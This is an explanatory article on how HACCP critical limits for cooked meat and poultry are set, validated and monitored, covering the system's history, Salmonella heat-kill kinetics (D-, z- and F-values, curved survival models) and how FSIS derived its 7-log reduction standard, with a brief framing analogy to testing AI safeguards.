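# How HACCP Critical Limits Are Validated and Monitored, and What the Same Would Take for AI Safeguards

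## What a critical limit is and how HACCP became law

Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point, or HACCP (pronounced "hassip"), is a system for making food safe by controlling how it is made, whereas older practice relied on testing the finished product. A food company works out what could make its product dangerous, picks the steps where it can prevent that, and sets a measurable limit at each, such as a minimum temperature or a maximum pH. Workers check the process against those limits during production. US law requires producers of meat, poultry, seafood and juice to use HACCP, and a 2011 act imposed very similar duties on most other food companies.

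Workers check food against a critical limit, such as a minimum cooking temperature, because they cannot see whether bacteria have survived. A thermometer gives a reading in seconds, while a laboratory test for Salmonella takes days and destroys the piece of chicken being tested. The limit is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that links it to the bacteria. Developers of AI systems have a comparable problem with safeguards such as filters on dangerous requests, since they can measure a filter's behaviour in tests far more easily than the harm it prevents.

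### One chicken product, seven principles

A plant might cook diced chicken breast, chill it and sell it for people to eat straight from the pack. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the part of the US Department of Agriculture that inspects meat and poultry, describes this class of product in its *HACCP Model for Full Cooked-Not Shelf Stable Roast Beef*. A full heat treatment makes such food safe to eat without further cooking, but it must stay refrigerated or frozen. Since customers don't have to cook it, the plant can't rely on a later step to make up for an undercooked batch.

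The plant's team writes its safety plan by following seven principles. The standard American version of these principles is in *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997), by the National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods (NACMCF), which advises the US food agencies.

1. Conduct a hazard analysis. The team lists whatever could go wrong at each step, then keeps the hazards that are reasonably likely to hurt someone if nobody controls them, weighing how severe each is and how often it occurs. Salmonella on raw chicken stays on the list. Metal fragments may stay or go, depending on the state of the plant's machinery.
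2. Determine the critical control points, the steps where control is essential. For Salmonella the step is cooking. A rinse that removes some Salmonella from the raw meat does not qualify, because the oven deals with the same bacteria later. Chilling is a second critical control point, because some bacteria form spores that survive the oven and grow again if the meat cools slowly.
3. Establish critical limits. Suppose the team writes that every piece must reach 165 °F (74 °C) at its centre. FSIS publishes tables of time and temperature combinations for chicken, and a plant can take its limit from them.
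4. Establish monitoring. At the oven's exit a worker pushes a probe into several pieces every half hour and writes down the temperature, the time and their initials. Continuous measurement is better where equipment allows it. A run of readings that drifts downwards also gives staff a chance to adjust the oven before the product fails.
5. Establish corrective actions, in writing and in advance. If the two o'clock reading is 161 °F, the plant has a deviation. It holds everything that left the oven since the last good reading, decides whether to recook or destroy it, finds the cause and records what it did.
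6. Establish verification. Someone other than the person with the probe checks the thermometer's calibration, reads through the logs and perhaps sends samples to a laboratory.
7. Establish record-keeping, which covers the plan, the science behind it and the daily logs.

NACMCF defines a critical limit as a maximum or minimum value to which a plant must control a biological, chemical or physical parameter to prevent a hazard, eliminate it or reduce it to an acceptable level. The plant can choose what to measure. In the committee's example, a frozen beef patty needs the equivalent of 155 °F (68 °C) for 16 seconds. One plant sets those figures as its limits and probes the patties. Another sets limits on oven temperature, humidity, belt speed, patty thickness and composition, and relies on the combination to cook every patty to that standard. The second plant can monitor its limits continuously,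 but it has to infer the patty temperature that the first plant measures directly, and a thicker patty or a drier oven can make that inference wrong.

A critical limit marks the edge of safety, so a sensible plant leaves a margin. *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996), the FSIS rule that brought HACCP to meat and poultry, encourages firms to set limits stricter than the regulations or the data require, so that food still meets the legal standard after a small deviation.

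### Counting bacteria in powers of ten

Microbiologists usually count bacteria by spreading a diluted sample on a plate of nutrients and counting the colonies that grow. Counts range from a handful per gram to many millions, so microbiologists write them as powers of ten, with a million cells as 6 log and a thousand as 3 log. They describe a treatment by how many powers of ten it removes. A 1-log reduction means the treatment kills 90% of the cells, and each further log means it kills 90% of those left.

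| Log reduction | Share killed | Expected survivors from 1,000,000 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100,000 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 5 | 99.999% | 10 |
| 7 | 99.99999% | 0.1 |

These rows look more alike as percentages than they are. A treatment that kills 99.9% of bacteria looks nearly complete, but it leaves a thousand cells alive out of a million. The last row is a probability. If ten portions each started with a million cells, about one would still contain a living cell after a 7-log treatment.

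A critical limit is the thermometer reading that is supposed to achieve a required log reduction in bacteria. For cooked poultry in the US, the requirement is a 7-log reduction in Salmonella. Working out the critical limit from that requirement takes experiments on how fast heat kills the organism.

Testing the chicken itself, rather than inferring that it is safe, causes delay and is likely to miss rare contamination. Suppose one portion in a thousand carries Salmonella and the laboratory never misses it. A plant that tests 60 portions from the batch will find nothing 94% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one contaminated portion, it would need to test about 3,000. NACMCF makes the same point without the numbers and warns that too small a sampling plan can give firms a false sense of security. It prefers physical and chemical measurements for monitoring and reserves microbiological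 tests mainly for checking the system as a whole.

### Would it work, did we do it, is it still working

People in the industry mix up three HACCP activities with similar names: validation, monitoring and verification. Validation establishes whether a control would work if the plant carried it out properly. Codex Alimentarius' *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (1969), the international text that governments last revised in 2022, defines it as obtaining evidence that a control measure, "if properly implemented, is capable of controlling the hazard to a specified outcome". Monitoring checks whether the plant is carrying out the control now. Verification determines, with checks beyond the routine measurements, whether the control has been operating as intended. Surak (2021), in *Codex Principles of Food Hygiene 3.0*, places validation before full production, monitoring in real time, and verification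 either during the run or after it.

In the chicken plant, validation is the evidence that 165 °F at the centre kills enough Salmonella in this product, and that this oven can bring every piece to that temperature. Monitoring is checking the temperature with a probe every half hour. Verification includes testing the probe in a reference bath to see whether it is still accurate.

Each can fail while the other two look fine. If a worker fills in the log without using the probe, the limit is still sound and the thermometer still accurate. If the thermometer reads five degrees high, workers will honestly record temperatures that appear to meet the limit but are wrong, until somebody calibrates it. If the limit itself is too low, a plant with accurate thermometers and records can meet it on every shift for years and still sell contaminated food. American regulators and restaurants learned about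 this last kind of failure in 1993. By then, the idea of a measured limit was already two decades old in one part of the food industry.

### From space food to federal rules

Pillsbury, the baking-products company, joined the US space programme's food work in 1959, according to Food Safety Magazine, and NASA's Paul Lachance set strict limits on the pathogens allowed in astronauts' food. The team first tested the finished product, as the rest of the industry did. NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone* reports that this meant destroying one batch after another when irregularities turned up.

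From 1963 the Apollo programme gave its contractors reliability guidelines, based partly on Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, a military method for finding the points where a system can fail. NASA wrote them mainly for spacecraft hardware, but it counted food as mission-critical too. Lachance and Howard Bauman, Pillsbury's microbiologist, came up with three principles: identify where a hazard could get in, work out how to control it there, and monitor those places with frequent measurements. NASA counts critical limits among the four principles that came later. They were needed because frequent measurement is of little use until someone has decided which readings are bad.

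Pillsbury presented the system at a national conference in 1971, to little effect. That summer botulism from canned soup killed people, and the canners' own trade association asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees most food other than meat and poultry, for regulations. The FDA had Pillsbury train its inspectors, and in 1973 makers of low-acid canned food became the first companies under HACCP-type rules. The approach suited canning because the spores that cause botulism can survive ordinary boiling and grow in a sealed, low-acid can, and a canner can't sell a can after opening it to check. But a canner can continuously chart time and temperature in the retort, the pressure cooker that heats the cans, and hold back any load whose chart falls short.

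For the next twenty years canning remained the exception. In 1985 a National Academy of Sciences panel endorsed HACCP and recommended that it become mandatory for all food processors, as Food Quality & Safety recounts. The panel also called for a standing expert body, and the result was NACMCF, set up in 1988. Its 1992 paper laid down the seven principles, with critical limits third. (It listed records sixth and verification seventh. The 1997 version swapped them, because, as the food scientist Stier explains, every step needs records.)

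Meat inspection, meanwhile, still worked much as it had since 1906. Federal inspectors looked at, felt and smelled every carcass, at up to 91 birds a minute on poultry lines. The method was developed to keep diseased animals out of the food supply. In its 1995 proposal, *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems*, FSIS conceded that removing visible faecal matter does not assure the absence of harmful bacteria. It estimated that contaminated meat and poultry caused nearly 5 million illnesses and more than 4,000 deaths a year, though the surveillance behind such estimates was patchy.

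An outbreak of E. coli O157:H7 from hamburgers sold by the restaurant chain Jack in the Box moved public opinion. The strain produces a toxin that can destroy the kidneys of small children. CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of Escherichia coli O157:H7 Infections from Hamburgers* counted more than 500 laboratory-confirmed infections and four deaths in Washington, Idaho, California and Nevada between November 1992 and February 1993. CDC's later *Defining Moments in MMWR History* put the number who fell ill above 700.

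The restaurants were cooking their patties to 140 °F (60 °C), the federal requirement at the time according to Food Safety News (2014). A kitchen could have cooked every patty to that temperature, recorded every reading, and still served live bacteria. Washington State had already raised its own minimum to 155 °F on newer evidence, but many restaurants there had not followed it. Food Quality & Safety quotes the judgement that cooking to 155 °F would have prevented the epidemic. The federal agencies were therefore at fault for keeping their limit after the science had changed, and the company for missing a stricter limit that was already law where most of its victims ate. The federal agencies later raised their limit to 155 °F.

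According to Food Safety News' *25 years later*, FSIS was already drafting HACCP rules when the outbreak came, but afterwards the meat and poultry industries lobbied for regulation to win back customers. The FDA issued its seafood rule in December 1995. FSIS followed with meat and poultry in July 1996, giving plants with 500 or more employees until January 1998 to comply and the smallest until January 2000. FDA's *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HAACP)* (2001) extended the system to fruit and vegetable juice after hazards had turned up in juice products. The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 avoids the name HACCP but imposes much the same duties on the other food companies that register with the FDA. The last of these companies came under the law in 2018.

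### Who writes the plan and who checks it

Before 1996, FSIS set exact cooking times and temperatures for many products and approved plant blueprints and equipment in advance. Some plants had come to assume that meat was fit to sell if the inspector found no problem, but an inspector working by sight and smell could not detect Salmonella.

Under the new rules, the regulator sets the required result, such as how much cooking must reduce Salmonella, and the firm chooses how to achieve it. When FSIS set standards for several cooked products in 1999, it stopped requiring a prescribed processing schedule and told plants to write critical limits that would meet the standards. Alice Johnson of the turkey producer Butterball told NASA that companies now had to "decide what to do and justify why we're doing it". Plans can differ even within one company. General Mills has a separate plan for each of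 the three North American plants where it makes Honey Nut Cheerios.

The law requires this justification. Under the meat and poultry regulations, a plant must repeatedly test whether its control points, limits, monitoring and corrective actions are adequate when it first puts the plan into practice, and it must keep the supporting documents for as long as the plan is in use. Inspectors then check both the documents and the daily work. *NRTE/RTE Regulatory Process* (2006), a training text, tells them to take a temperature at the control point with the plant's own calibrated thermometer and compare it with the plant's records, or to watch an employee measure and record the temperature. A faulty thermometer would mislead both the inspector and the employee, so the calibration record matters as much as the reading.

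HACCP records let inspectors see how a plant operated between visits. Jenny Scott of the FDA told NASA that before HACCP, plants did not have to keep safety records, so inspectors saw only the conditions on the day they came. She was more cautious about whether HACCP has made people healthier. Firms got better at preventing outbreaks during the same years that authorities got better at detecting them, so the effect is hard to measure.

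The weak spot has been the justification for the limits. In *HACCP Systems Validation* (2015), written more than fifteen years after the rules began to apply, FSIS reported that many plants had never properly validated their systems. Most had assembled scientific support for their plans, but many had not gathered data from their own production to show that the system worked there. In some cases poor validation had led to illness. An inspector can find a missed temperature in a log, but has to read the supporting science to notice that a limit was never right for the product.

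Outside the United States the common reference is Codex Alimentarius, the food code of two United Nations agencies, which adopted the same seven principles in 1993. Governments use it to write their own laws. Much as in the United States, businesses develop, implement and verify their controls, and the authorities make sure that they do. The third principle is "Establish critical limits" in NACMCF's version and, since 2020, "Establish validated critical limits" in the Codex version. Under Codex, a business can rely on published literature, official guidance or a third party's study instead of running its own experiments, but it has to make sure that the limit fully applies to its own product and process.

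## How heat-kill experiments become a time and a temperature

Microbiologists measure how much heat a food needs by adding bacteria to it, heating it and counting the survivors. From a few dozen counts, they can estimate how long the food must stay at a given temperature to kill a given share of the bacteria. Many American plants never run the experiment and instead use FSIS tables, which are based on a handful of laboratory studies on ground meat.

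### Killing bacteria at one steady temperature

McMinn, King and colleagues (2018), in *Processed Meat Thermal Processing Food Safety*, followed the usual steps with turkey breast, roast beef and ham at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They grew five strains of Salmonella separately and mixed them in equal numbers. The strains came from patients, a chicken ovary, a cheesecake and peanut butter. Microbiologists use this kind of mix, called a cocktail, because strains differ in heat tolerance and a plant can't control which ones arrive on its raw meat.

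The team worked the mix into ground meat until each gram held about 100 million cells. Raw meat almost never carries that many, but the experiment needs a high starting count so that some cells are left to count after several tenfold reductions. They then flattened one-gram portions to a thickness of one millimetre in sealed pouches and lowered them into a water bath at 54.4, 60, 65.6 or 71.1 °C (130, 140, 150 or 160 °F). Portions this thin reached the temperature of the bath in 4 to 12 seconds. They had to heat quickly because the researchers wanted to measure the effect of a steady temperature, without a long warm-up.

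At set intervals, the researchers removed three pouches, put them in ice water to stop the killing, and counted the surviving cells on plates. They had covered the Salmonella-selective medium with a thin layer of ordinary nutrients because heat injures some cells without killing them, and injured cells may not grow on the selective medium alone and so be counted as dead.

The researchers plot the logarithm of the count against the heating time. If the points fall on a straight line, the line has this formula:

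log N = log N0 − t / D

N0 is the number of living cells per gram at the start, N is the number after t minutes, and D is the D-value, the time that kills 90% of the cells at that temperature. The logarithms are to base 10. If D is 2 minutes, a million cells fall to 100,000 after 2 minutes and 10,000 after 4. Researchers estimate D by fitting a line through the data points and taking the inverse of its slope. McMinn and colleagues did this only when at least four time points lay on the straight part of the curve, and averaged the results of two trials.

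A straight line would result if every cell had the same chance of dying in each minute, no matter how long it had already been heated. The number dying per minute would then be proportional to the number still alive, N, as with radioactive decay. That gives dN/dt = −kN, where k is the rate of killing, and D = 2.303/k.

A plant that needs a reduction of n logs therefore holds the food for n × D. For cooked poultry, n is 7. Experiments rarely measure a reduction that large. McMinn and colleagues started with 100 million cells per gram and could not detect fewer than 100, so they could follow the decline for six logs at most. The seventh log comes from extending the line, which is accurate only if the line stays straight beyond the data.

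### From a few temperatures to all of them

Each bath temperature gives its own D-value, and D falls steeply as the temperature rises. If the researchers plot the logarithm of D against temperature, the points again lie close to a straight line. The z-value is the rise in temperature that cuts D tenfold. With z and one D-value at a reference temperature, Tref, anyone can calculate D at another temperature T:

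D(T) = Dref × 10^((Tref − T) / z)

Take some illustrative figures, a D of 2 minutes at 60 °C and a z of 6 °C.

| Temperature | D-value | Hold for a 7-log reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 54 °C | 20 min | 140 min |
| 60 °C | 2 min | 14 min |
| 66 °C | 0.2 min | 1.4 min |
| 72 °C | 0.02 min | about 8 seconds |

All four rows are equally safe, so a cook can serve pink beef after two hours or well-done beef after seconds. Small temperature errors matter, because food in an oven that runs 6 °C cool needs ten times as long.

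The calculation is most reliable within the range of temperatures that the researchers tested. Plants often cook at higher temperatures to finish quickly, and there the bacteria die too fast for anyone to measure a slope. Sindelar and King, two members of the Wisconsin team, reported in Food Safety (2013) that Salmonella in turkey fell by more than 5 logs as soon as the meat reached 160 °F. The D-value for a fast, hot process therefore usually comes from extending a line fitted to data from lower temperatures, and the further the line is extended, the more a small error in z matters. If z in the example were 7 °C instead of 6 °C, the required hold at 72 °C would be 16 seconds, and a plant holding for 8 would get only half the log reduction it expected.

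### Adding up the kill while food warms

Food in an oven never sits at one temperature. Its centre climbs, and the bacteria begin to die well before the centre reaches its peak. The F-value credits this by turning every moment of the heating curve into its equivalent at the reference temperature:

F = ∫ 10^((T(t) − Tref) / z) dt

T(t) is the temperature at time t. The term inside the integral is 1 at the reference temperature, 10 at one z above it and 0.1 at one z below it. F is in minutes, and dividing it by Dref gives the log reduction.

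Suppose the centre of a piece of chicken spends one minute at each of five temperatures as it heats up, with the same illustrative D and z.

| Temperature during the minute | Equivalent minutes at 60 °C | Running total (F) | Log reduction so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 °C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 57 °C | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.2 |
| 60 °C | 1.00 | 1.42 | 0.7 |
| 63 °C | 3.16 | 4.58 | 2.3 |
| 66 °C | 10.00 | 14.58 | 7.3 |

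The last minute gives 5 logs of reduction and the climb gives the other 2.3, so a plant that counted only the time at the final temperature would overcook. But counting the whole curve depends heavily on an accurate thermometer. If the probe reads 3 °C too high throughout, the true reduction is 2.3 logs rather than 7.3.

The curve also has to come from the part of the food that heats most slowly. Processors commonly aim for at least a 6-log reduction at that coldest spot, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Variability in the Thermal Resistance (D-Values)* (2022). Sausage makers call the same sum the P-value, for pasteurisation. *Validation of Commercial Pasteurization and Shelf-Life Evaluation of Finely Minced Cooked Chicken* (2026) uses it for two-kilogram chicken sausages in a steam chamber.

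Few plants do the integral by hand. *Use of the AMI Process Lethality Spreadsheet* describes a spreadsheet that adds up the kill from a temperature record, sponsored by the American Meat Institute Foundation, the research arm of a trade association. The user has to supply D, z and the reference temperature, and choosing them takes more judgement than the arithmetic. Milkowski (2012), in *Calculating Thermal Inactivation of Pathogens*, advised plants with several pathogens to worry about to use the one with the largest D near the final cooking temperature. They should then look for a published value from the food closest to their own in type and composition, checking first that both foods are cured or both are uncured. A plant in a hurry could instead pick a study with a small D, which might overstate the kill.

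### Roast beef, poultry and the American tables

The oldest American table exists because people wanted rare roast beef. After several Salmonella outbreaks from rare beef in the 1970s, the US Department of Agriculture required processors to cook it to at least 145 °F (62.7 °C), which is too hot for it to stay rare. The industry asked for an alternative, and the department said it would consider one if it got D-values for Salmonella in meat. Seven trade associations paid for the study, and the department approved the protocol. S. J. Goodfellow and W. L. Brown published the results as *Fate of Salmonella Inoculated into Beef for Cooking* in the Journal of Food Protection (1978).

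They combined six strains, four of them from outbreaks linked to meat, and mixed them into very lean ground beef at about 17 million cells per gram. They sealed one-gram portions in test tubes, heated them in water baths at three temperatures and ran each experiment three times. D was 61 to 62 minutes at 125 °F, 3.8 to 4.2 minutes at 135 °F and 0.6 to 0.7 minutes at 145 °F. From these values they estimated z at 10 °F (5.6 °C).

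The three points do not lie exactly on a line. D fell about 15-fold over the lower ten degrees and about 6-fold over the upper ten, and three temperatures are too few to show whether the bend is real or just scatter. Government statisticians fitted a line to the data and read the cooking times off it. That line gives 37 minutes for a 7-log reduction at 135 °F, although seven times the measured D is about 28 minutes. It gives 121 minutes at 130 °F, 12 at 140 °F and 5 at 144 °F.

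In addition to their test-tube experiments, Goodfellow and Brown put small bags of inoculated beef into the centres of roasts weighing 16 to 18 pounds (7 to 8 kg) and cooked the roasts in hot water. When the centres reached 130 °F, the Salmonella count had already dropped from about 11 million per gram to a few thousand. After 30 minutes at 130 °F, one sample of two still held Salmonella, and after an hour neither did. The roasts needed less than the two hours given in the table because they had been warming for a long time and because their centres rose another 1 to 3 °F after they left the tank.

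Dry roasting killed the bacteria less reliably. They injected bacteria just under the surface of smaller roasts and cooked them in an ordinary oven at 250 °F (121 °C). When the centres of five-pound roasts reached 135 °F, the surface of one still had more than 240 live Salmonella per gram. Ten-pound roasts cooked the same way had no detectable Salmonella. The surface of a roast is hotter than its centre, so temperature alone can't explain why these bacteria survived.

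The department turned the times into regulations. When it stopped prescribing cooking schedules, it kept the times as optional guidance called Appendix A, and processors began to use them for ham, hot dogs, luncheon meat and jerky as well. Food Safety Magazine points out that times derived from ground beef in tubes are not necessarily valid for every product.

Separate tables for poultry came out in 2005, based on two studies from 2001. In one of them, *Modeling non-linear survival curves to calculate thermal inactivation of Salmonella in poultry*, Juneja, Eblen and Marks (2001) mixed eight types of Salmonella into ground poultry with 1% to 12% fat, heated it quickly to temperatures between 58 and 65 °C, and estimated the time needed for a 7-log reduction at each fat level. The time also differed between chicken and turkey, so FSIS publishes separate tables for them.

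The FSIS *Cooking Guideline for Meat and Poultry Products* (2021) gives a hold time of 13.7 to 26.9 seconds at 160 °F (71 °C), depending on species and fat content. The diced chicken plant set its limit at 165 °F. If z is about 10 °F, as in Goodfellow and Brown's beef, the hold time at 165 °F falls to roughly 4 to 9 seconds, about as long as a worker needs to get a steady reading from a probe. That is why the plant can write down a temperature without a time.

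For poultry with more than 12% fat, FSIS tells plants to use the times for 12%. Juneja and colleagues did not test poultry that fatty, and Salmonella tends to survive heat better in fattier meat, so those times may be too short. FSIS says they will still be enough if the oven is humid enough.

The Wisconsin work checked the tables forty years after the roast beef study. McMinn and colleagues found that at 60 °C and above, a 6.5-log reduction took about as long as the tables allow, both for Salmonella and for the strains of E. coli that make the toxin from the Jack in the Box outbreak. At 54.4 °C (130 °F), the bacteria died more slowly than the tables imply. In all three products, Listeria monocytogenes, a bacterium that can grow in a refrigerator and is often fatal to frail people, survived heat better than Salmonella did. Sindelar and King reported early results in which a reduction of more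 than 5 logs at 130 °F took under 2 hours for Salmonella and under 4.6 hours for Listeria.

This is awkward for FSIS, which accepts Salmonella as the reference organism because heat that destroys it should destroy most other pathogens. The gap is much smaller at higher temperatures. At 160 °F, Listeria in turkey lost more than 5 logs within ten seconds. A plant that cooks chicken to 165 °F therefore has much less reason to worry than one that holds beef at 130 °F.

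### What makes bacteria harder to kill

A D-value applies only to one organism in one food. Goodfellow and Brown found that Salmonella survived significantly longer in ground beef than other researchers had found in broth. Whole muscle protects the bacteria better than ground meat does, so tables based on ground meat may understate the heating that whole cuts need.

Fat seems to protect cells by changing how much moisture they hold. Lard is the extreme case. FSIS accepts 158 °F (70 °C) with no hold time for ordinary meat in a moist oven, but for rendering animal fat it points to a rule that requires at least 170 °F (77 °C) for at least 30 minutes. That rule may well be stricter than necessary, but nobody would suggest rendering fat with no hold time.

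Bacteria survived on Goodfellow and Brown's five-pound roasts because the surface dried out. In dry air, water evaporates from the surface and cools it. As the surface dries, its salt and sugar become more concentrated, and bacteria tolerate heat better in those conditions. A large roast has less surface for its weight and dries more slowly. D-values from sealed tubes hold only while the surface stays moist, so a plant that relies on them has to control the humidity in its oven as well as the temperature.

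A calculation from D-values can overestimate the kill in a real oven. In *Thermal Inactivation of Salmonella and Listeria Monocytogenes in Beef Patties, Chicken Patties* (2018), McMinn, Sindelar and colleagues cooked patties, chicken tenders and frankfurters in impingement ovens, which blow jets of hot air at the food. Based on the D-values, Salmonella should have dropped by at least 5 logs the instant the meat reached 71.1 °C, but in cooking runs of four minutes or less it did not. Salmonella also outlasted Listeria in these ovens, the reverse of the result in sealed pouches. The toughest organism can therefore depend on the oven as well as the food, which is relevant to diced chicken on a conveyor because it is cooked in a similar way. McMinn has since built a web calculator, the Hydrated Surface Lethality tool, to help processors with such estimates. Provisioner, a meat trade magazine,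 warns in its description of the tool that seemingly minor changes in recipe, shape, humidity or heating rate can matter.

Slow warming is another problem, because the climb in temperature does not always add to the kill. McMinn, Houser and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of D- and z-values for Salmonella, Listeria monocytogenes, and Shiga toxin-producing* E. coli, tested the earlier figures in a pilot plant. They stuffed inoculated beef into casings about 10 cm across and steamed it in gentle steps up to 54.4 °C. Two hours at that temperature killed fewer than 4 logs of Salmonella, and a 5-log reduction took at least four hours.

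The researchers then went back to the water bath, putting some pouches straight in at 54.4 °C and warming others over three hours to imitate the centre of the beef. D was 10.3 minutes for the first group and 23.3 minutes for the slow-warmed one. Cells that spend hours in heat they can survive can make protective proteins, known as heat shock proteins, which probably account for the difference. Even the larger D doesn't fully explain the pilot-plant result. Two hours divided by 23.3 minutes gives a reduction of a little over 5 logs, but the reduction in the beef was less than 4.

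This is hard to reconcile with the 1978 roasts, which were clean after an hour at the same temperature. The two studies used different strains, and the older one cooked in water at 165 °F, while the steam in the newer one never exceeded 57.2 °C (135 °F). The centres of the older roasts therefore probably spent less time in the range where cells can adapt, and they overshot their target afterwards. If so, the 130 °F line in the table is safe for some ways of cooking and unsafe for others. McMinn and colleagues support the tables for final temperatures of 62.8 °C (145 °F) and above, and a meat industry foundation paid for their study too. The chicken plant's small pieces warm in minutes and finish at 74 °C, so this danger hardly applies to them.

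The D-value also depends on the strain. Wong de la Rosa, Daniels and colleagues (2020), in *Validating Thermal Lethality to Salmonella enterica in Chicken Blood*, included Senftenberg 775W, a strain well known for its heat resistance that Goodfellow and Brown had not used. They heated blood from a rendering plant and measured a D-value of 0.61 minutes, or 37 seconds, at 82.2 °C (180 °F). Extending Goodfellow and Brown's line to that temperature gives about a hundredth of a second. The strain can't be the whole reason for the gap, because Goodfellow and Brown tested beef rather than blood, and the blood needed time to warm up. Still, the gap shows that a D-value can be useless far from the conditions in which it was measured.

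*A Scoping Review of Thermal and Nonthermal Technologies for Listeria monocytogenes Inactivation* (Guzel and Okur, 2026) covers 74 studies on ready-to-eat meats. Of the 18 that used heat, 6 tested only one strain of Listeria. Across all 74, 53 did not report the meat's fat content and 51 did not report its water content, so a plant looking for a study that matches its product often cannot tell whether it has found one.

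### When the line bends

Some survivor curves are not straight. A curve may start with a shoulder, a period in which few cells die, and may end in a tail, where the last survivors die much more slowly than the rest. Either one makes n × D too short a heating time if the D-value comes only from the steep middle of the curve.

A small heat-resistant minority is enough to cause a tail. Suppose that 999 cells in every thousand have a D of 1 minute and the remaining one has a D of 3 minutes. The curve looks straight for nearly three logs, and extending that line gives 7 minutes for a 7-log reduction. The reduction actually takes 12 minutes, because by then only the heat-resistant cells are left.

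The chicken blood experiment produced both shapes. At 82.2 and 87.8 °C the killing picked up only after about a minute, and at 87.8 °C it slowed down again after three. Wong de la Rosa and colleagues tried several models on their data, including this one:

N(t) = (N0 − Nres) × e^(−kt) × e^(kS) / (1 + (e^(kS) − 1) × e^(−kt)) + Nres

S is the length of the shoulder in minutes, k is the steepest rate of killing, and Nres is the number of cells in the tail, which the model treats as never dying. With S and Nres at zero, the formula reduces to the straight line. With a shoulder but no tail, the time to a 7-log reduction is roughly S + 7D, so the team reported that time instead of relying on 7 × D. Part of their shoulder may not be biological, because they poured the blood into preheated metal vessels and it was probably still warming for some of that first minute.

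Juneja and colleagues had the same problem in ground poultry, where many of their curves bent. They estimated a lag time and a D-value for the later, steadier part of each curve, then used both to calculate the time to a 7-log reduction. The research behind the poultry tables therefore already allows for a shoulder, which a plain multiple of D would miss.

Peleg, Mattick and colleagues (2001), in *Calculating Salmonella inactivation in non-isothermal heat treatments from non-linear isothermal survival curves*, dropped the straight line altogether. They heated Salmonella in two sugary liquids at 55 to 80 °C and described the curves with a power of time:

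log (N / N0) = −b × t^n

Both b and n change with temperature. When n is 1, the curve is straight and b equals 1/D. When n is above 1, killing starts slowly and speeds up, and when n is below 1, it starts fast and slows down. The simple F-value sum works only when the curve is straight, because a minute at 66 °C then kills the same share of the surviving cells whether it comes early or late. Otherwise, that share depends on how the cells have already been heated, so the kill during a rise in temperature has to be calculated with a differential equation.

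There is no agreed replacement for the straight line. In January 2003 the Institute of Food Technologists brought forty scientists to Orlando to argue about curves that don't fit it, and its summary, *Kinetic models for microbial survival during processing*, calls some of the discussion "impassioned". The line is still used partly because it is easy to use and partly because its errors are hard to see. Tails tend to appear where there are few survivors left to count. McMinn and colleagues saw them near the detection limit of their plates and left those points out when they fitted their lines. They also tried models with a tail, but judged the straight line the more suitably cautious choice. Leaving the points out is defensible, since counts of a few colonies are noisy, but it means that their D-values describe the first 5 logs or so of reduction much better than the last 2.

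In *Thermal inactivation of Salmonella on chicken wings*, Cano, Wei and colleagues (2022) dipped wings in a broth of five Salmonella strains, which left about 300 million cells on each, and cooked them in an air fryer or a small convection oven. Thermocouples in the middle of uninoculated wings recorded the temperature every 15 seconds. The team put those readings into the F-value integral, with a z of 5.34 °C and D-values from other researchers' work on ground chicken. By this calculation, the wings should have lost 9 logs of Salmonella after 7.0 to 8.1 minutes.

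The counts fell steeply, and after ten minutes they were below 100 cells per wing, the fewest the team could measure. But when the researchers incubated the rinse water overnight, so that even a few survivors could multiply, they still found Salmonella at every cooking time shorter than 22 minutes. A 9-log reduction of 300 million cells leaves an average of 0.3 per wing, so a few positives at eight minutes would not be surprising. But the same calculation predicts essentially no survivors at 15 and 20 minutes, so it doesn't explain the positives at those times.

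Cano and colleagues suggest that some cells were only injured, and that a probe in the middle of a wing doesn't show the temperature everywhere in it. A tail in the survival curve would produce the same result. Dry skin would too, since the bacteria were on the outside of the wings in a stream of hot air, while the D-values came from ground meat.

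## How the required log reduction is chosen

A plant can use a kill curve to work out how long to heat chicken for each tenfold cut in Salmonella, but the curve doesn't show how many tenfold cuts are needed. That number depends on how many bacteria the raw meat carries, how much of it a person eats, and how often a live cell can be allowed to reach the plate. Microbiologists can count the bacteria on raw meat, but somebody has to decide how many survivors are tolerable.

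### From a starting load to a target

Suppose raw chicken carries 10,000 Salmonella cells per gram, so a 100 g serving starts with a million cells. If each cell lives or dies independently, and m cells survive on average, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − e^(−m).

| Log reduction | Average survivors per serving | Chance of at least one survivor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | more than 99.99% |
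| 6.5 | 0.32 | 27% |
| 7 | 0.1 | 9.5% |

Turned around, the same arithmetic gives the reduction R that a process needs:

R = log (cells per gram × grams per serving / tolerated survivors per serving)

If a 100-gram serving of raw chicken carries 10,000 cells per gram, a regulator who accepts an average of 0.1 survivors per serving needs a 7-log reduction, and one who accepts 0.001 needs 9 logs. If the chicken carried only 10 cells per gram, 4 logs would be enough to reach 0.1 survivors per serving. We therefore can't judge whether a required reduction is strict or lax without knowing the starting load.

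A single surviving Salmonella cell can make a person ill, but the probability is low and not well known. It rises if the cell multiplies before the customer eats the chicken.

### The dirtiest sample in the survey

FSIS's *Performance Standards for the Production of Certain Meat and Poultry Products* (1999) required a 7-log reduction in Salmonella for cooked poultry and a 6.5-log reduction for cooked, roast and corned beef. FSIS's *Lethality and Stabilization Performance Standards for Certain Meat and Poultry Products* (1998) gives the calculations behind these figures.

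FSIS had recently surveyed raw meat across the country, including 285 samples of ground chicken and 296 of ground turkey. Its laboratories estimated the number of Salmonella by diluting each sample in steps, incubating three tubes at each of three dilutions, and inferring the most likely count from which of the nine tubes grew bacteria. Chicken samples with a countable number typically held about 1.3 cells per gram, but FSIS based the poultry standard on one sample that held 2,300.

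Nine tubes give only a rough count, and freezing injures cells. FSIS assumed that the test had a 30% chance of detecting a single cell in a frozen sample. At 37,500 cells per gram, the test would then have returned 2,300 or less only 2.4% of the time, so FSIS took 37,500 as the worst case for the true count.

The agency assumed a serving of 100 g of cooked poultry. Meat loses about 30% of its weight in cooking, so the serving starts as 143 g of raw meat containing 5.4 million cells, or 6.7 logs.

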